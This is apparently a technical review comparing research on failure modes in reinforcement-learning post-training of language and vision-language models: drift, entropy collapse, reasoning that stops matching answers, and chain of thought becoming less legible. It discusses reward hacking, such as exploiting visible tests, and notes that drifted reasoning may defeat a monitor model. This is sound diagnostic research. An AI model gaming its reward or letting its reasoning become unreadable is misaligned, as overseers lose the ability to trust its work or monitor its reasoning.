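At least some of CPO++'s robustness seems to go beyond familiarity with the kind of false text used in the test, even though it had trained on such text. The version trained only on counterfactual images, whose rejected examples paired true reasoning with the wrong image, still lost less than half as much accuracy as DPO did.

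Still, this doesn't test endogenous drift, which is supposed to need no outside disturbance, because the researchers introduce one. A one-word swap is a fair stand-in for spontaneous variation, since the model could easily have written either version, but a prompt with 80% false reasoning is more like misleading input from someone else.

The researchers could test this directly, without interference, by sampling, say, 20 responses to each X-ray and counting how often the diagnoses disagree. They could do this for the base model and after SFT, DPO and CPO++. If disagreement rose from the base model to the DPO model, that would be evidence that fine-tuning causes the instability.

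Yang and colleagues don't make this comparison. The "lung opacity" example uses a model after DPO, and the interference test compares DPO with versions of their own method. The SFT model appears only in the accuracy results, and the base model is in neither instability test. The base model might have been just as sensitive to wording, or more so.

Their claim that instability in the reasoning "remains unexplored" is also too strong. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) had already described "Visual Thinking Drift" in models that reason about video, classified it as a form of hallucination, and proposed reinforcement fine-tuning as a remedy. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) still uses the term and proposes probability-based rewards to reduce "thinking drift".

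### When the answer and the reasoning come apart

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, provide evidence that bears more directly on the argument. (VLMs are vision-language models, and chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They tested five open models that other teams had trained with RL from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. The test used simple visual questions, such as how many objects there are or which one is in front.

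Adding a false caption to the question lowered the models' accuracy substantially, and so did starting their reasoning with a false statement and letting them continue. After the false statement, two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, gave the correct option a probability close to zero. Adding a few words of doubt ("but I think") after the statement restored much of the lost probability. So these models could still get the right answer from the image, but had been following the text instead.

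Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. They call this faithfulness, but say it measures only consistency between reasoning and answer, not whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process. Three judge models all agreed on 89% to 94% of cases.

The models that best withstood false reasoning were also the most inconsistent between their reasoning and their answers, even on unaltered questions. A model's reasoning might start from the false statement and support the wrong option, but its final answer would still be right. For SpaceR, one of the more robust models, the probability of the correct answer on the unaltered question predicted whether the model would withstand false reasoning with a score of 0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Vision-R1, the score was 0.637. SpaceR's answer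 seems to depend mostly on the visual input rather than on its reasoning.

This makes the interference test harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues conclude from CPO++'s nearly flat accuracy that it grounds its reasoning in the image. But a model that based its diagnosis on the image and ignored its own reasoning would also have a flat curve. In their notation, P(z | t, v) would equal P(z | v), so thinking consistency would be stable even though the reasoning had no effect on the diagnosis. Checking whether CPO++'s diagnoses agree with its written reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

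Zhao and colleagues then tracked consistency between reasoning and answer while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 47,000 visual questions. A response got a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone. As training went on, accuracy generally rose, but consistency tended to fall, even on ordinary questions. Unlike the X-ray experiments, this compares earlier and later versions of the same model.

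The reward helps explain why training didn't prevent the fall in consistency. Two responses that give the correct answer both get a reward of 1, even if the reasoning in one supports that answer and the reasoning in the other argues for a different option. This doesn't explain why consistency fell. One possibility is that the model became more certain of its answers without any pressure to keep its reasoning consistent with them.

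They tried two remedies:

- **Misleading examples in training.** On 40% of occasions, most training questions came with a caption or an opening line of reasoning, which was as likely to be right as wrong. This made the model much more robust to false captions and less so to false reasoning, but consistency still declined.
- **A reward for consistency.** The model got credit only if its answer was correct and its reasoning agreed with it. This preserved consistency. When they combined it with the misleading examples, however, training settled on a shortcut, which was to follow the captions and opening lines that happened to be right.

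They also report that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets. Consistency declined with all three data mixtures, so that finding is more secure than any comparison between the mixtures.

The closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two Gemini models, were more robust and much more consistent, and often acknowledged that the caption conflicted with the image. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in current open training methods and isn't inherent to the task. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't exact. They could write the false reasoning directly into an open model's response but could only ask a closed model to begin with it. They also left out cases where a closed model gave no answer.

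This loss of consistency is a better candidate for a fourth kind of drift, because it happens over training steps and someone who monitored only accuracy, KL and entropy could miss it. But it isn't spontaneous, and it overlaps with reward drift. If developers want reasoning that supports the answer, a reward for the answer alone scores responses too highly when their reasoning doesn't support it.

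### When the reasoning becomes hard to read

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study a different change, in which a model's reasoning moves away from ordinary human language. They leave out models that take images. They measure language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts of KL(P_human ‖ π)

where P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can compute this distribution, but the theorems only need it to exist. Because the average is over human texts, the drift is large when the model has almost stopped producing things that people would write.

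They prove three theorems about training with a reward for the final answer alone:

1. RLVR permits unlimited language drift.
2. SFT permits drift only up to some finite limit.
3. For any limit on language drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

A small case illustrates the first theorem. Suppose people write readable reasoning 99% of the time and garbled reasoning 1% of the time, and both always lead to the right answer. A policy that writes readable reasoning only 1% of the time has a language drift of 4.5 nats. If it writes readable reasoning only once in a million responses, the drift is 13.6 nats. The reward is the same in every case, so it doesn't limit the drift. Similarly, when there is no KL penalty, the reward doesn't constrain the split between A and C in the toy case.

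The proof depends on a very loose model of training, in which an RLVR run is any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run is any sequence whose error on the training texts never rises. The model includes neither GRPO's actual updates nor a KL penalty. So the theorem shows that a run with enormous drift is possible, not that training is likely to produce one. Sullivan and Koller say this, and add that an SFT run could drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

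The finite limit for SFT may not be much of a restraint either. It depends on the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of the probability that people would write a text to its probability in the training data. For texts hundreds of tokens long, this ratio could be extremely large.

The third theorem supports the paper's most worrying conclusion, that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance. But the paper's definition of language drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning, so drift can grow even when the reasoning still matches what people write. Suppose people and the model write identical reasoning, and people get the answer wrong 10% of the time. If the model errs 1% of the time, its language drift is 0.14 nats. At one error in a million it is 1.06 nats, and at zero errors it is infinite.

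Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift could come entirely from the answers, but argue that on a task where people mostly fail, a model that kept the human reasoning would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, so the words would no longer mean what they used to. The model could instead write correct reasoning that people rarely produce but can easily read, such as an unusual proof in plain English. This would be far from typical human text but still be legible.

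### Language drift on unfamiliar tasks

The theorems don't predict when language drift will occur. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that it accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. If the base model can already do a task, RL can make that behaviour more common. Otherwise, training has to find new behaviour, and the reward doesn't depend on what language that behaviour is in.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, using three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model five times with SFT and five times with RLVR. To measure legibility, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten different points and had three other small models guess the final answer from each shortened version, without the question. A guess counted if it matched the first model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

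| | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.63 | +0.01 |

The last column is the area between the two legibility curves when SFT and RLVR have similar accuracy, and a negative number means that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. The first column combines Sullivan and Koller's counts of correct first answers and correct last answers, because the base models often answered the question and then went on to invent and answer new ones. For Qwen, about two thirds of the gain from RLVR came from learning to stop after answering the question.

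The pattern fits the hypothesis. Qwen could already do most of the task, and its reasoning stayed as legible as after SFT. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their reasoning became less legible by comparison. But with only three models, we can't separate the effect of the task's novelty from the effects of other differences between them.

Like the X-ray study, this experiment doesn't measure legibility before training. RLVR might have made the reasoning less readable, or it might have left the reasoning much as it was while SFT made it more readable, because the SFT models learned from worked solutions written in a clear, standard form.

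The examples suggest that some of the illegibility is plain confusion. When asked how many jewels someone has if she has two fewer than a friend with 25, one Llama model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" but gave the correct answer of 23. Another called $100 the cost of a dog when it was the cost of grooming the dog, and also got the right answer. A reward for the final answer can't distinguish these errors from sound reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the errors are much milder than the unreadable passages people have found in the reasoning of frontier models.

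Separate runs also seem to drift in different directions. For Llama and Gemma, a run's reasoning was less intelligible to other runs of the same model when both were trained with RLVR than when both were trained with SFT. For Qwen, the reverse was true. So a second model with the same training would not necessarily be a good monitor for the first.

Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the trade-off between readability and reward. They point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Discouraging the mixture made the text easier to read but lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also reports that rewarding a small model for accuracy alone reduced its language consistency to zero, but adding a reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy. Keeping to one language is a less strict requirement than writing clearly, and Sullivan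 and Koller doubt whether mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

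## Are the causes external, and can the kinds be told apart?

Yang and colleagues say that earlier research traces all three kinds of drift to external causes. That is true only if "external" means outside the writing of a single response, and in that sense their own fourth kind has an external cause too. Developers can often tell the kinds apart, but they need more than the reward and KL curves, because one kind can lead to another and several share early signs.

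### Three meanings of "external"

Yang and colleagues call the outside causes "environmental or data-centric" but don't say what they are outside of. There are at least three possibilities:

- outside the model's weights, like a reward function or a user's question
- outside the training loop, so that the cause doesn't depend on the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating
- outside a single generation, so that the cause isn't in the process of writing one response with fixed weights

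Some kinds of drift would still happen if nothing outside the training loop changed, including the prompts, the reward function and the users' questions. These kinds therefore don't need an external cause.

Generalisation drift would partly disappear if the mix of questions stayed fixed. A model with uneven abilities does worse only when the mix changes, so the cause of that decline is external in every sense. Forgetting would continue, because training updates damage abilities that the reward doesn't cover.

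Reward drift would also continue, since a fixed reward with a fixed error is enough to produce it. The error is still one of the causes, and it usually lies outside both the weights and the training loop. In the toy case, correcting the score of B removes the problem. But the error stays constant, while the drift is a change in how often the policy produces B, which the training loop causes.

Policy deviation and entropy collapse would happen even with a perfect reward. The clipping rule contributes to entropy collapse. It is not part of the weights, but its effect depends on them, since clipping had no bias towards lower entropy in a model with random parameters.

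| | Outside the weights? | Outside the training loop? | Outside a single generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven abilities meet new questions | The new questions are | Yes | Yes |
| Forgetting | No | No | Yes |
| Reward drift | The reward's error is, except in DPO | The error is, but the policy's move towards it isn't | Yes |
| Policy deviation | No | No | Yes |
| Entropy and diversity collapse | No | No | Yes |

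The claim also fits badly with the research it describes. Yang and colleagues cite five works for policy drift and entropy collapse, including the DAPO paper. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to keep entropy from collapsing. This changes the update rule rather than the environment, which suggests that DAPO's developers did not blame the environment for the collapse.

"External" could more charitably mean outside a single generation. The claim is then true of every category but not very informative, because research on training is about how weights change, and they don't change while a model writes a response. The X-ray model's sensitivity to the words "lung opacity" also has an external cause in this sense, because training produced the weights that make the diagnosis depend on those words. CPO++ tries to remove the sensitivity by changing the weights again.

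The causal diagram in the same paper also treats "endogenous" drift as an exogenous variable, which in causal modelling means one with no causes inside the diagram. The diagram has four variables: the input X, the reasoning T, the predicted diagnosis Z and the drift D. Arrows run from X and D to T, and from X, T and D to Z, but no arrow points to D. This is partly a difference in terminology, since drift can arise inside a language model even if the diagram omits its causes. But the diagram then doesn't show where the drift comes from, which is what should distinguish it from the other three kinds.

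### How one kind leads to another

The toy case with the flawed reward shows how the kinds can follow from one another. The correct answers A and C score 1, the persuasive wrong answer B scores 1.5, and the other wrong answer D scores 0. Lowering β lets the policy move further from the reference:

| | Reference | Optimum, β = 0.25 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.79 | 2.07 |
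| Average proxy reward | 0.75 | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| Probability of B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Groups of eight with equal scores | 1.7% | 1.0% | 73% |

While the policy is close to the reference, the reward's error does little harm because B is rare. As the policy moves away, B becomes common, so policy deviation leads to reward drift. The reward also favours B most, so the policy concentrates on it and entropy falls. At β = 0.1, nearly three quarters of groups contain only B, so GRPO learns nothing from them.

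The remaining groups mostly make things worse. For example, if a group contains seven copies of the wrong answer B and one of the correct answer A, GRPO gives A an advantage of −2.65 and each B +0.38.

Correcting the reward at this point would help only slowly. If B now scored 0, only 27% of groups from the policy at β = 0.1 would contain both correct and wrong answers, compared with 98% from the reference policy. A developer who finds the error late may do better to retrain from an earlier checkpoint with the corrected reward.

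A real run wouldn't pass through exactly these policies, and any of the links can fail. If the reward is accurate, the policy can move away from the reference and get better. A policy can also exploit the reward without losing variety. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, the policy can still give many different long answers. Equal scores are harmless when the policy gets them by having learned the task, as the agent that Pu and colleagues trained eventually did.

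Someone who looks only at the end of the run might also mistake the last stage of the chain for convergence. Without a KL penalty, a policy stops changing when the scores within every group are equal, so its reward and KL curves flatten.

### Faults introduced on purpose

Two classifications from 2026 deal with failures in training runs. Zhang and colleagues drew on earlier research to choose their types of failure, then caused them deliberately. They trained models on an arithmetic-style task while a program interfered with the rollouts, rewards, updates or tools, at different strengths and times. Their collection, RFT-FaultBench, has 768 runs with faults and 11 without. The faults belong to five families:

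| Family | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated reward, suppressed reward, reward hacking |
| Generation | Empty, repetitive, very short or very long responses |
| Optimisation | KL explosion, frozen updates, entropy collapse |
| Credit assignment | Wrong value estimates, unstable advantages, misattributed delayed rewards |
| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls, corrupted observations, episodes that end wrongly |

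The families mostly correspond to parts of the training system, and most of the types within them are symptoms. Reward hacking matches reward drift. KL explosion is a sudden form of policy deviation, and it shares a family with entropy collapse, as the two share a category in the three-part division. No family or type corresponds to generalisation drift. Zhang and colleagues recorded signals only from the training task, so they couldn't have detected a loss of ability on other tasks.

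The benchmark can't settle whether drift has external causes, because a program introduced every fault from outside. But entropy also gradually decreased in the healthy runs, where nobody interfered. In this scheme, a decrease in entropy is a fault only when it happens too quickly.

Their detector learns what normal training looks like from healthy runs. It then measures how far a new run departs from normal in its reward, KL, entropy, returns (the accumulated rewards) and response quality, combines these departures into one score, and flags the run as faulty if the score is above a threshold. Without the comparison with healthy runs, the share of faulty runs detected fell from 79% to 12% for obvious faults, and from 59% to 1% for subtle ones.

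Zhang and colleagues summarise detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of faulty runs that the detector flags with the share of flagged runs that are faulty. The scores were 87.96% for obvious faults and 73.88% for subtle ones. Because so few runs were healthy, a detector that flagged every run would have scored higher, at about 98% on the obvious faults and 99% on the subtle ones. The share of faulty runs caught is therefore more informative than F1. The published figures imply one false alarm among the 11 healthy runs, too small a sample to estimate how often false alarms would occur in practice.

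Identifying the type of fault was harder. The average F1 score across the 16 types was 85.51% for obvious faults and 42.16% for subtle ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about how the signals changed over time, the score for subtle faults fell to 35.86%. So the order and pace of changes help with diagnosis, and comparing only the start and end of a run would lose some of that information.

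Even these results may be optimistic. The benchmark includes only runs in which a program found the expected signs of the fault. This makes the types look more distinct than they would in ordinary training, where several problems can occur together and a fault may not show its usual signs.

They also let a language model choose new training settings after each diagnosis. The anomaly score fell in 46.25% of cases, which they describe as a preliminary success. But random variation alone could lower the score about half the time, and they did not compare the results with reruns that left the settings unchanged. The median score got 5.84% worse. For faults in the optimisation family, which includes KL explosion and entropy collapse, the score fell in only 27% of cases.

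### A catalogue of accidental failures

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes failures that nobody planned. The book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, draws mainly on its author's own experiments with one or a few graphics processors. For each failure, its catalogue gives the early signs, a cause and some remedies. Four entries are relevant here:

| Failure | Early signs | Cause given | Main remedies |
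|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Token entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, and responses become identical | The same clipping limit in both directions | Raise the upper limit, use Clip-Cov, lower the learning rate |
| Advantage collapse | Scores within each group stop varying | Every attempt passes, or every attempt fails | Change the prompts, use larger groups |
| Reward hacking | Reward is flat or rising, KL rises, responses become repetitive nonsense | An exploitable reward and a weak KL penalty | Strengthen the KL penalty, penalise repetition |
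| Reference drift | Reward and KL rise, held-out scores fall | A KL penalty that is too weak | Strengthen the KL penalty, stop earlier |

The catalogue groups failures partly by what a developer sees and partly by the component involved, then separates individual entries by cause. Separating by cause is most useful for entropy collapse and advantage collapse. In both, scores stop varying within a group. In entropy collapse, this is because the policy keeps giving the same answer. In advantage collapse, the answers may still differ, but the problems are so easy or so hard that every answer gets the same score. A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem may need easier problems, and raising its entropy might achieve nothing. The three-part division has no category for advantage collapse, since a model can stop learning without drifting.

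Verma also warns that when advantages stay at zero, only the KL penalty still drives the updates, and the model may collapse into repeating one string. This is hard to reconcile with the penalty's formula, because the penalty is smallest when the policy matches the reference and so should pull the policy back towards it. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the run with a KL penalty did better than the run without one after most groups contained only successes.

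Reward hacking and reference drift overlap much more. The catalogue explains reference drift as the policy gaining reward by exploiting the reward function while moving further from the base model, which is both reward drift and policy deviation in the three-part division. The two entries differ mainly in what the developer sees, which is degenerate text in one case and falling held-out scores in the other. The catalogue has no separate entry for forgetting.

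A series of six runs, in which Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix software bugs, shows how one failure can hide another:

1. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and responses shrank to about four tokens.
2. Clip-Cov and a small KL penalty stopped the fall, but the reward was still sparse and noisy.
3. With stronger versions of the same measures, entropy was stable but the reward declined. Verma's diagnosis was a bias towards long responses.
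4. Averaging the loss differently and rewarding partial progress produced the first stable learning signal, but the model overfitted a small set of tasks.
5. With about 280 tasks and a constant learning rate, the run collapsed after about 20 steps.
6. With a lower learning rate that decreased over time, and stronger entropy control, training was stable to step 146 but stopped improving.

This differs from the toy case, where each kind of drift helps cause the next. Here the bias towards length may have been present from the start, but the first run collapsed before the bias could become visible. The series can't show exactly which change fixed which problem, because several runs changed more than one thing. Verma makes the same point about the second run.

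The catalogue's timings also call for caution. It lists collapse from a constant learning rate as typically coming after 80 to 200 steps, but its example, the fifth run, collapsed by step 22.

### Diagnosing a run: reward up, KL up, held-out quality down

Suppose a developer trains a model to write code and rewards it for passing a set of visible tests. The pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, and KL rises steadily. The model's average score on a held-out benchmark falls from 60% to 52%. Half of the benchmark is new coding tasks, and half is other kinds of question.

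The rise in KL is policy deviation by definition, so it only confirms that the policy has moved. The fall in held-out quality could come from reward drift, forgetting, or overfitting, in which the model learns solutions that work only on the training tasks. Entropy collapse could accompany any of these.

The evaluation could also be at fault, which is easy to check. Verma describes runs in which training and evaluation used different chat templates, the formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. The sign of this mismatch is a high rate of badly formatted answers in evaluation but not in training. Results can also depend on how the model generates its answers. After RL, one 14-billion-parameter model scored 16.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME when it always chose the most probable token, but 23.6 points lower in a separate test of its extended reasoning mode.

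If the evaluation is sound, the next step is to score the model's solutions to the training tasks with hidden tests that the reward didn't use. The developer should also report the two halves of the benchmark separately. Suppose that before training, the model passed the hidden tests on 48% of both the training tasks and the new coding tasks, and scored 72% on the other questions. These outcomes after training would all produce the same benchmark average of 52%:

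| Training tasks, hidden tests | New coding tasks, hidden tests | Other questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 34% | 70% | Reward drift |
| 76% | 34% | 70% | Overfitting to the training tasks |
| 70% | 66% | 38% | Forgetting |
| 54% | 52% | 52% | Reward drift and forgetting |

Independent scoring separates reward drift from overfitting. In both cases the model does badly on new coding tasks, but a model with reward drift also fails the hidden tests on its training tasks, whereas an overfitted model passes them. Testing other abilities then reveals forgetting. In the mixed case, the model has improved slightly at coding, but much less than its scores on the visible tests suggest. Strictly speaking, overfitting is not generalisation drift here, because the new coding tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

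Entropy alone wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since it also falls in healthy runs. It is more useful alongside pass@k and the share of groups whose scores are all equal. If average accuracy on the hidden tests rises but pass@k falls, that points to diversity collapse. Verma recommends treating low entropy alone as a warning, and stopping the run only if scores have also stopped varying within groups and held-out performance isn't improving.

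Fresh rollouts can show whether the updates relied on outdated samples. For a stored group of rollouts, Park and Chang calculate how much the log-probability of each token has changed since the policy generated it, then average the squares of these changes so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. They call the result "policy drift", but it measures rollout mismatch.

For rollouts that the current policy has just generated, the result should be zero. If it isn't, the generation and training software are computing different probabilities for the same policy. When a compressed 4-bit copy of the model generated the rollouts, Verma found that the probability ratio was outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 for 18.6% of tokens. This kind of mismatch can occur alongside any row of the table, and it might explain why the updates went wrong.

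Trying a remedy can be less informative than these measurements. A stronger KL penalty is one suggested remedy for both reward hacking and reference drift, and it could also reduce forgetting, so the cause is still unclear if held-out scores recover after the developer strengthens it. Rerunning the training with better tests and the same KL penalty would be more informative. If the model had been exploiting the visible tests, its hidden-test scores should improve, whereas forgetting would probably continue much as before.
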